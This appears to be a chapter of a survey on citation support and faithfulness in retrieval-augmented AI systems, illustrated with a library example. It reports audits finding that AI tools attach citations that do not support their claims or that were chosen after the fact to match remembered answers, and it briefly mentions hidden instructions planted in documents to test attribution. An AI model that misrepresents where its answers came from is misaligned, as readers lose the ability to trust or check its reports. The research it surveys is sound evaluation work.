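Reporting has drawbacks too. It usually takes at least one extra run of the model, and a visitor who doesn't know the rules can't judge which source is right. Too many warnings would also teach people to ignore them. The library could limit these problems by answering visitors from its own documents and sending the conflicts to the staff, who can check them. For passages from the open web, it could show both answers or decline to choose.

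If the log also keeps the model's answer without the passages, an auditor can get a first indication of whether the passages changed the answer, without rerunning the model.

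## Whether the cited sources support the answer

An auditor can rerun the model without the passages, but a visitor sees only the answer and its citations. The visitor can open the cited document and check whether the cited passage states or implies the claim (citation support). Citation support is easier to check than whether the claim is true or whether the model used the passage.

### The "according to" test

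Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues formalized this idea as a test called "attributable to identified sources" in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A claim s is attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

The claim needs a definite meaning before the judge can test it. Suppose someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers, "He was 25 years old." The judge first expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released." A passage that says he was born in February 1943 and the album came out in November 1968 supports the claim, even though it doesn't contain the number 25. The date of the answer matters too. D1 supports "You can keep a book for 21 days" in March 2026 but not in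 December 2025, because the new rule starts in January.

Rashkin and colleagues left it to other tests to assess whether a claim is true and how good its source is. "You can keep a book for 14 days (D2)" passes their test because D2 gives that loan period, and it would pass even if D2 were wrong.

### Recall and precision

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang applied the test to whole answers with two measures:

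citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need a source

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

They counted every statement about the outside world as needing a source, even "The Pope is Catholic". Suppose the library's service writes four sentences:

1. "You can keep a book for 21 days (D1, D3)."
2. "The 2019 rules allowed only 14 days (D2)."
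3. "The library opens at 9 (D3, D2)."
4. "Late returns cost 10 cents a day."

Each of the first three sentences has a source that fully supports it and the fourth has none, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. Two of the five citations are irrelevant, D3 in the first sentence and D2 in the third, so precision is 3/5 = 0.6.

Recall or precision alone is easy to game. A system could get high recall by citing every page on the web for every sentence, or perfect precision by citing a source for only its safest sentence.

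Some audits instead count whole answers, which pass only if every statement is supported. This standard is much stricter for long answers. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a 12-statement answer passes only 54% of the time.

### How people and models judge support

People disagree fairly often about whether a source supports an answer. Liu and colleagues had three people judge each of 250 answers, and pairs of judges agreed a little over 82% of the time on the hardest judgement. Reading the sources is also slow, so most recent audits use a language model or a smaller classifier. The software splits the answer into statements, fetches the cited text and classifies each statement as entailed by the text, contradicted by it or neither.

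The result depends heavily on whether the auditor requires a source to support a claim or only not to contradict it. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested 200 claims about rare diseases against the abstracts of the papers cited for them. It found that 53% of the claims followed from the abstract and 1% contradicted it. The other 46% were on the same topic, but the abstract neither stated nor denied them. An auditor could therefore report 53% or 99% success, though the full papers may have supported some of the claims that the abstracts did not.

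Models tend to make certain mistakes when judging whether a source supports a claim. According to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), leading models that check legal citations mistake a shared topic for support, and accept citations to the right case but the wrong page. A model could also approve a claim because it learned the same fact in training, even if the cited source doesn't support it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, therefore tells its judge not to use outside knowledge. Results also vary by model. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), one model flagged 15.9% of 4,649 biomedical citations as leading to the wrong paper, while another flagged 10.6%.

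Researchers can correct for a judge's errors if they measure them. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues did this in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's AI Overviews on health. Their classifier found support for 47.1% of cited statements. They also checked 100 statements by hand. The classifier accepted 51 of the 67 that people judged supported (76.1%) and 3 of the 33 that people judged unsupported (9.1%). If s is the true share of supported statements, the classifier should accept

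0.761 × s + 0.091 × (1 − s) = 0.471

which gives s = 0.567. The corrected estimate is therefore 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide because the correction rests on only 100 statements.

### Audits of search, legal, medical and news products

The first large audit covered four AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) in early 2023. Liu and colleagues asked each one 1,450 questions and had 34 people judge the answers. Average recall was 51.5%, ranging from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity, and average precision was 74.5%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, but the judges rated its answers the least useful. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution that its sources supported but that didn't answer the question.

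These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the products have changed a great deal. The legal figures are more recent, but also ageing. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three legal research tools between March and May 2024. They wrote or selected 202 questions, registered them in advance and graded the answers by hand. A second person graded a sample of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims, so their rates combine errors of fact with errors of support.

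| Tool | Accurate, with valid sources | Incomplete or declined | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but Magesh and colleagues point out that this was true only in that the links led to real documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by another judge.

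LexisNexis has since released a new version of its tool, but *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites the 2024 range of 17% to 33% for commercial legal tools. It also mentions a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count shows that the problem persists in practice, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many filings used AI without such errors.

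*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), by Wu, Wu and colleagues, describes SourceCheckup, an automated tool that checks whether cited sources support medical answers. The team used it to test five models on 1,200 questions, checking more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. The preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that the tool agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. Models without web access produced valid links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search didn't invent links, but nearly half of its responses included at least one statement that the sources didn't support.

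The largest news audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and journalists rated more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%, according to the media association AIB's summary, *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Sourcing problems included missing and misleading attributions as well as incorrect ones, so the 31% doesn't measure how often cited sources failed to support an answer. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

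### Three recent audits of Google's AI Overviews

The best evidence on current products concerns Google's AI Overviews, but the three main audits appear to disagree.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). For the New York Times, the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches using questions from a standard factual test. The Decoder reports the results in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google said the study had "serious holes". In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues used health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations.

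| Audit | What it counted | Compared with | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 single claims | all pages the overview cites | 11% |
| Oumi, in The Decoder | correct answers | the linked pages | 56% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements | pages cited for that statement | 43% after correction |

Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from counting different units. In the first audit, only 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim. The 58% figure is close to Oumi's 56%, though Oumi used different questions and counted only correct answers.

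The 11% may also be too high. Xu and colleagues didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

The health results are harder to reconcile. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, while Agnoli and colleagues estimate 56.7% for health statements. The first figure comes from only 74 overviews, and a claim is more likely to be supported somewhere in all the cited pages than on the pages cited for that statement. The HealthBench questions were also longer and more complex than ordinary searches. Statements that contain more claims are also more likely to include an unsupported one. If each claim independently has an 11% chance of being unsupported, about 30% of sentences with three claims will contain at least one unsupported claim.

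Agnoli and colleagues also found 4,996 factual statements with no citation, which count as failures when measuring recall. Including them lowers the corrected share of supported statements to about 40%, leaving aside statements whose cited pages the researchers couldn't read. The methods differ too much to compare this figure safely with the 51.5% from 2023, but citation support is clearly still a problem in a product with billions of users.

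Accuracy can also improve while support gets worse. Between Oumi's two runs, in late 2025 and early 2026, Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

### What a support check catches and misses

A careful check catches invented sources, real sources on another subject, and claims that the source contradicts. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. Measuring recall also catches missing citations, which can hide serious errors. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeat points from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software suppressed citations to cases marked as overruled but left the claims in the answer.

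Other errors pass a citation check because the cited text does support the claim. Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That case is real and still stands, but the tool relied on its description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an earlier case that the Supreme Court had since overruled. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal check should also ask whether the source has authority for the claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the source's current status. A checker needs information from outside the cited document to answer that.

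A judge may accept or reject a quotation depending on how much of the surrounding text it reads. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court wrote that the company Linden had announced it would recognize users' full intellectual property rights in the game Second Life. Westlaw's tool reported that the court itself had recognized those rights. An extract beginning with "recognize" would seem to support this, but the full sentence shows that Linden made the promise. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* receives only the question, the claim and the quotation, so it would miss a qualification in the sentence after the quotation.

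Claims that combine sources create the opposite risk, that a check will reject a good answer. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct because the two together do. Splitting the sentence into two claims would also work, but it wouldn't help with "The loan period is now a week longer", which follows only from reading D1 and D2 together. SourceCheckup could reject this claim because it requires at least one individual source to support each statement.

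Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because the check starts from what the answer contains. "You can keep a book for 14 days (D2)" has perfect recall and precision even if D1 was in the context. Lexis+ AI, for example, described a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, but didn't mention that the court struck the law down in that decision. Finding such omissions requires reading the rest of the source and searching the store for passages that disagree. In the health audit, missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost when graded against doctors' criteria.

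Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported it and how it scored on accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them, 40.4% against 39.2%. This may be because the model wrote its answers from parametric knowledge and found matching pages afterwards, which a support check can't detect.

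## Whether a citation names the source the model used

When a model answers from its parametric knowledge and then attaches a passage that agrees, researchers call it post-rationalization. Because such citations pass a support check, Wallat and colleagues define a stricter property, citation faithfulness. A citation of a document for a statement is faithful if:

- the system retrieved the document for this answer;
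- the document supports the statement;
- the document causally affected the statement.

A retrieval log and a careful reader can settle everything except the cause, which takes an experiment.

Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. According to Wallat and colleagues, their citations are unfaithful by design because the model had not seen the sources when it wrote the answer. In most RAG systems, the model reads retrieved passages and writes the citations along with the answer. These citations may be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be.

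### Planting a phrase in another document

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text elsewhere in the context should not move it, as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The test had three steps:

1. The model answered search questions from five retrieved passages and cited them.
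2. The researchers took a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document.

It did so in 12% of cases when the altered document was a random one, 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates cover only the new answers in which the original phrase reappeared, which were 63% to 70% of the total.

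In Wallat and colleagues' test, the model cited a document 57% of the time after they had planted the right words in it. They summarize this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized, but the test doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary answers, where nobody plants words in the sources. That share could be higher or lower.

### The same test with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation. In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television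 episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

They also added a control, which runs the same context without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage, words planted) − P(cites the passage, no words planted)

For a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by construction. Taking the planted words away restores the original prompt, and the model always picked its most probable token, so it would repeat its original answer and citation. These are the results for such passages:

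| Dataset | Claims whose citation moved | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia and RAGTruth uses other web text, so a rate from one collection may be a poor guide to the rate in another. The control subtracts nothing here, so it can't explain why all four rates are far below 57%. The two studies used different models, phrases and citation formats. In the answers that Wallat and colleagues show, one phrase can have several citations, so their model could cite the altered document and still cite the original.

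The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. Khan and Bhuyan first counted citations of the altered passage anywhere in the new answer and got rates of 79% to 90%. But they had chosen passages that the model already cited, so the rate without planted words was 100%, and planting lowered it by 10 to 21 percentage points. When they counted only citations attached to the same claim, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%, though three of the four datasets had too few questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues looked for the original phrase in the new answer, so their 55% may be less inflated, but they had no control to show by how much.

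Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model. The training rewarded correct final answers and, for one agent, also steps of the search. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven points, but it could have missed a smaller improvement. The result makes sense because the reward didn't depend on which passage an agent cited. However, every model received the same five passages, and the agents might cite differently when they run their own searches, as they normally do.

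### Whether a moved citation was unfaithful to begin with

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a citation may also move because the altered passage now supports the answer. Suppose the library's service answers "You can keep a book for 21 days (D1)", and a researcher appends "keep a book for 21 days" to D3, the opening hours. D3 now contains the rule, so citing it is not an error for a model instructed to answer from the passages. This explanation is weaker for "Heath Ledger plays the", which doesn't name the role. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how often each explanation fits.

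The test also compares two separate runs. The model may have taken "21 days" from D1 in the first run and from the altered D3 in the second, in which case both citations were faithful. Wallat and colleagues note that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. An unchanged citation doesn't prove much either, since a model that answers from memory could cite D1 every time as the closest match. Moved citations are good evidence that a few matching words can determine which label a model writes, but they don't show what caused any particular answer.

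Changing the fact itself gives stronger evidence. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. If the model still gave the original number, that number must have come from memory, because the context no longer contained it. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of claims in six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation, about the same share as claims taken from the passages. In the library example, this would mean the model still answers "21 days (D1)" after D1 is changed to 28 days.

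These rates depend on the size of the change. For the Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model may therefore normally use a passage and reject it only when the altered date looks absurd. Abbas and colleagues accept that, in such cases, their method would wrongly count a claim the model took from the passage as coming from memory.

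### What happens inside a model when it cites

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it adds a citation. They used activation patching, which runs a model on two similar prompts, copies one component's output from one run into the other, and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

Their model was Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. One prompt contained the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked for the capital of Uganda. The other asked the same question but had an irrelevant document. At the end of the answer, the researchers compared the model's score for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, with its score for a full stop. They measured the effect of each patch as

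(difference after the patch − difference in the run being patched) / (difference in the other run − difference in the run being patched)

Suppose the bracket leads by 3 points with the relevant document and trails by 2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component into the irrelevant run cuts the deficit to 0.5, that component has restored (−0.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 30% of the tendency to cite.

Citing depended on many components together. Replacing the output of a single attention head in layer 15 with its output from the irrelevant run removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite. But when the replacement went in the other direction, no single head restored much of it, and useful heads typically restored 10% to 30%.

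Whether the model cited the document seemed to depend in large part on matching names. Early layers marked that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, swapping the model's internal vector for "Uganda" in the question between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. The model's internal representation of the answer had less effect than van Dort and Heuss would expect if citing depended on how the model had found the answer. They suggest that a separate, shallow process running alongside answering may determine whether the model cites.

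That conclusion needs more evidence. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't tell how far the two processes overlap. They studied one small model, with one document at a time. The irrelevant documents kept the type of fact and changed the names, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model would cite a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. The Batman example suggests that models sometimes do cite documents that match this loosely.

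The researchers also restored more than 90% of missing citations in their simple test by strengthening the components involved in citing by 20%. But a model that cites more often when a relevant document is present doesn't necessarily use that document more.

### When two copies and the model's memory agree

The causal part of the definition has a problem when an answer has several causes and fewer would have been enough to produce it, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the store holds D1 and an exact copy of it, and the generator may also have learned the 21-day rule in training. The table gives invented probabilities that the generator answers "21 days".

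| Passages in the context | Generator that learned the rule | Generator that did not |
|---|---|---|
| D1 and its copy | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| D1 only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The copy only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Removing D1 or the copy alone lowers the probability of "21 days" by only 0.01. Removing both lowers it by 0.36 for the generator that learned the rule, which will probably still give that answer. Removing both lowers it by 0.91 for the generator that didn't learn the rule, which will almost certainly say something else.

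If "causally affected" means that the answer would have changed without the document, citing D1 is unfaithful in both columns. That seems wrong for the second generator, which must have taken the rule from one of the copies. A more sensible test is whether D1 alone raises the probability above its level with no passages. It does in both columns, from 0.60 in the first and 0.05 in the second to 0.95. But the other copy also passes this test, so the test can't establish which one the model used.

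Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that about a fifth of the questions in a sample about long documents depended on a fact that also appeared outside the marked location. For example, a report might give a figure in a chart and repeat it in the summary. The researchers then selected questions with such copies and masked parts of the pages. In four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when the marked location was masked, but not when every known copy was masked. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers. The researchers also point out that no pattern of masking can show which copy a model read.

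#### Removing passages at random

More elaborate methods remove many combinations of passages. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the context into sentences or other pieces and then:

1. remove a random subset of the pieces, many times over;
2. measure how probable the original answer is each time;
3. fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from the pieces that remain.

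The formula is

logit(p) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i v_i

The function logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), which converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. The variable v_i is 1 if piece i remains and 0 if it was removed. The weight w_i is that piece's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few pieces. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

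The method handles the library's duplicates better than removing one passage at a time, but still imperfectly. Fitting the formula to all four rows for the generator that learned the rule, without forcing any weights to zero, gives D1 and its copy a weight of 1.39 each. If the store held only D1, its weight would be 2.54, so adding the copy nearly halves D1's score. A sum of separate weights also can't express that either passage alone is enough, so it predicts 0.73 for the empty context instead of the true 0.60. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on passages with copies elsewhere, the marked passage got about a third of the score of a passage without copies.

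Shapley values, another common way to divide credit, average a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. In this example, they give D1 and its copy 0.18 each. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a similar result for two identical AI models. Each gets half the credit, so the scores don't reveal that either model could be removed. This matters for RAG because, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) observes, documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

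The practical remedy is to treat all the passages that state a fact as one group and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues used a model to find the copies. Removing the copies it found had 78% of the effect of removing all the copies in their annotations, with both effects measured beyond that of masking the marked location alone. If the library staff removed the group, they would see that their passages raise the probability of "21 days" from 0.60 to 0.96, and that the generator's memory accounts for the 0.60. They would still not know which copy the generator read, but they rarely need to.

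### Whether support is all a reader needs

Many people would say that a citation only has to support the claim, even if the source didn't cause the model to make it. A historian who remembers a date and then looks up a source for the footnote has cited it properly, because the source is still evidence for the date. It is also easier to check whether a source supports a claim than whether it caused the model to make the claim, especially when the document store contains duplicates.

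This argument is right for a single claim when the reader opens the source, understands it and has reason to trust it. But the comparison with the historian also assumes that the model checks its sources as a good historian does. A good historian reads the source before citing it, corrects the date if the source disagrees, and looks for opposing evidence. A model that attaches a passage because a few words match may do none of this.

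The cause matters, for example, when someone edits the store, because a model that was answering from memory may keep giving the old rule and citing D1. A support check should catch that error after the edit, but the staff couldn't have used it to predict the error beforehand.

Automatic checks may miss the error even then. Abbas and colleagues ran a standard support classifier on answers that models gave when shown their edited passages. Even when it read only the cited passage, it was no better than chance at telling answers based on the passages from those based on memory. In the main test of cited passages, none of the 35 claims from memory had a cited passage that contained the stated number, so an accurate support check would have rejected them all. The classifier failed to detect that the numbers differed. Abbas and colleagues attribute the result to models choosing citations that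 agree with their answers, which explains why support checks fail on ordinary passages but can't explain the failure here.

Where the answer came from also matters when the model ignores contrary evidence. For example, a generator that remembers "14 days" might cite D2 because it agrees and ignore D1, which contradicts it. A citation chosen this way is weak evidence. If a false claim has a 10% chance of being supported by accident in any one passage, the chance that at least one of ten independent passages supports it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. An answer that started from D2 could still be wrong, but a reader who knew that it started from memory would have a reason to check the other passages.

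Some readers can't judge the source. A patient who sees a citation to a clinical paper may be unable to tell whether the paper applies to people of their age. They have to trust that the model took age into account, which it didn't if it only matched the name of a drug. Van Dort and Heuss cite research in which even misleading explanations increased people's trust in AI answers, and they worry most about people who depend on these systems and lack the expertise to check them.

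Causal methods can also find sources that a support check would miss. If a model misreads a passage, the passage doesn't support the resulting claim, but ContextCite can still identify it as the origin of the mistake. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to manipulate the model's answers, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time.

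### Choosing the evidence before writing

One remedy is for the system to select its quotations first and then write the answer from them. Wallat and colleagues consider such methods more likely to be faithful than asking for citations along with the answer. The strictest version gives the generator only the selected quotations. If the library's system selected D1's sentence and dropped the other passages, D2 and D3 could not affect the wording of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues similarly used ContextCite to pick the most influential sentences and had the model answer again from those alone, which also improved its accuracy on two sets of questions.

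This narrows the possible causes but doesn't remove the model's memory. The generator could still ignore D1 and write "14 days". Memory could also lead the system to select D2. The citation would then be faithful, because the answer would depend on D2, but the answer would still be wrong.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained models to list their evidence documents before reasoning. Their method, CRAFT, rewards a correct answer, the right list of documents, and reasoning that uses only the listed documents and agrees with them. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-document questions, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 35.8% to 53.1%. The share of its answers that a judging model rated consistent and well supported rose from 58.5% to 83.9%. Liu and colleagues call this property faithfulness, but state that it concerns the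 written reasoning, not the model's internal causes. The model also still has all the documents in its context while it writes, including those it did not list.

### Rewarding faithful citations

Another approach is to reward the model for citing passages that affect its statements. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate the reward by removing passages:

reward = log p(statement | cited passages only) − log p(statement | everything except the cited passages)

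The reward is high when the cited passages are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the context is not. In the library example with two copies and a generator that learned the rule, citing D1 alone earns ln 0.95 − ln 0.95 = 0, because the other copy fully replaces it. Citing both copies earns ln 0.96 − ln 0.60 = 0.47. The reward therefore favors citing every copy, which suits an editor who wants every source of a fact. If the generator gave the rule the same probability without any passages, every choice of citation would earn about zero, and the reward would not train the model to prefer any of them.

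Chuang and colleagues used the reward to choose among up to ten candidate citations for each statement, and then to train the model. The two steps together raised a combined measure of citation recall and precision from 73.8 to 79.1. GPT-4o assigned those scores by judging whether the cited text supported the statement, so they show that citation support improved but not whether the citations also became more faithful. When Abbas and colleagues tested the two halves of this reward as ways to detect answers from memory, both were only somewhat better than chance.

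Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planting test during training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would need no human or model as a judge, but they haven't tried it. A model could learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage and still answer from memory. The method would also sometimes penalize a model for citing a passage that, with the planted words, does support the claim.

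A system could instead warn readers about claims that probably came from memory. The best signal that Abbas and colleagues found was how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the exact word in question. Averaged over six models, it ranked a claim from memory above one from the passages 79% of the time. That is too inaccurate for routine warnings, because claims from memory are uncommon. If missing such a claim is c times as bad as giving a false warning, warnings are worthwhile only when the share that are correct exceeds 1 / (1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half the warnings must be correct, but at most 45% of those based on this signal were. If a missed claim is three times as bad, the threshold falls to a quarter, and warnings would have reduced the total harm from both errors by 32% for the largest Qwen model but by little or nothing for the other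 five.

When a model answers from memory, the simplest honest approach is to label the answer that way. Wallat and colleagues say that a faithful model should then either cite itself or give no citation. The library's service could write "21 days (from training, not from the library's documents)", so that the visitor would know to check the answer and the staff would know that the service hadn't used D1. Current models can't be relied on to apply this label correctly. Van Dort and Heuss instructed their model never to cite information that it hadn't taken from the document, but it still produced some spurious citations.

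## Correcting, replacing and deleting what is in the store

Whether an answer came from a document or from the generator's memory matters most when somebody changes the store. The library's staff can add, correct or delete a document, or replace the whole collection. Each kind of change can fail in a different way, so each needs its own test.

### What each change should achieve

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) explains that researchers who edit model weights judge a correction by its reliability, generality and locality. The same criteria suit a store. Suppose the library raises its limit from 21 to 28 days and the staff change the number in D1.

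- Reliability: the service now answers "28 days" when a visitor asks how long they can keep a book.
- Generality: it gives the same answer to other wordings of the question. A stricter test would include consequences, such as a book borrowed on 1 March now being due on 29 March.
- Locality: its answers about opening hours stay the same.

In a RAG system, generality depends on the retriever as well as the generator. When the question is "What is the loan period?", BM25 still retrieves only the outdated D2, no matter how carefully the staff edit D1.

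An added document should pass the same tests, except that it may answer questions the service previously couldn't. For deletion, *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) proposes that search results should be indistinguishable from those the system would have returned if the document had never been inserted. Replacing one collection with another succeeds if the answers follow the new collection wherever the two differ and the search works as well as before.

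### The Wikipedia swap of 2020

Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing the index would update the system's answers. They built one index from Wikipedia as it stood in December 2016 and another from December 2018, and listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates. They then asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. The table shows how often the system named the leader for each year.

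| | Leader in 2016 | Leader in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

With 82 questions, sampling error could move the two higher rates by about 10 percentage points, far less than the gaps between the columns. The swap therefore changed most of the answers without any retraining. Some of the 12% may have come from the new index rather than memory, since an article about an office often names the previous holder too. About three answers in ten were wrong even with the matching index. The researchers did not report whether the swap changed answers about leaders who had stayed in office.

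Several features of this test made success more likely. The generator had only 400 million parameters, and small models generally recall fewer facts. It had also been trained to answer questions using retrieved passages, whereas most current systems use general-purpose models. Wikipedia's editors had spent two years updating the articles, so most mentions of a leader changed together. Someone who edits a single document in a store may leave the old information in others.

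Current models can follow a document almost without exception or mostly ignore it, depending on their instructions and on what else the passage contains. Even a model that accepts a correction may not apply it. In *BlindToChange* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max had to suggest European heads of government for an official working group on border security. One of its searches returned a Wikipedia sentence saying that Viktor Orbán was Hungary's prime minister "from 2010 to 2026". The model answered correctly when asked directly whether Orbán was still in office, but it did not apply this information to the task, which the study classifies as a reasoning error. The update would therefore pass a test consisting only of the direct question.

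*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) compares ways of correcting systems that process their documents in advance, where the processed version goes stale when the text changes. Once many updates had accumulated, the best policy tested was to retrieve the relevant update and put it in the prompt. However, this result covers only cases where both the search and the reading succeed. The search ranked the right update first no matter how many had accumulated, and the test used only questions that the model answered correctly from the corrected text.

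### New documents that change old answers

Adding documents can change answers that nobody meant to change. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) kept the model, prompt and number of retrieved passages fixed while expanding a collection of web pages from one part to seven. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 400 search questions twice with each collection. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, which would look like no change on a dashboard.

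The individual answers moved much more. Since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, Ning and Li subtracted this ordinary variation:

excess churn = disagreement between collections − disagreement within a collection

This came to 10.25 percentage points (21.125% − 10.875%). On 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave the same answer twice with the small collection and a different answer twice with the large one. One answer changed from "The Devastator" to "The Executor", the name of another ship. Another changed from "unknown" to the correct actor. Because gains and losses like these partly cancel, average accuracy barely changed. On 200 quiz questions, only five answers changed in this way.

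Few operators expand a store sevenfold at once, and adding a single document should change the results far less. But even with BM25, one addition can affect the scores of other documents. If the library adds nine notices that mention books, 10 of its 12 documents will contain the word "book", and the word's rarity value will fall from 0.98 to ln(1 + 2.5 / 10.5) = 0.21. D1 will then score much lower for "How long can I keep a book?", and nine more documents will compete with it. The staff could catch such effects by running a fixed list of questions several times before and after each change and comparing the answers to each question.

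### Deleting D1

Suppose the staff delete D1 and a visitor asks how long they can keep a book. The service answers "14 days (D2)", which is wrong. The deletion has still worked by Mukkuzhi and colleagues' definition, because the service retrieved what it would have retrieved if D1 had never existed. If the staff delete D2 as well, only the opening hours remain in the store. A generator that learned the old rule may still answer "14 days", now without a source, unless its instructions make it decline.

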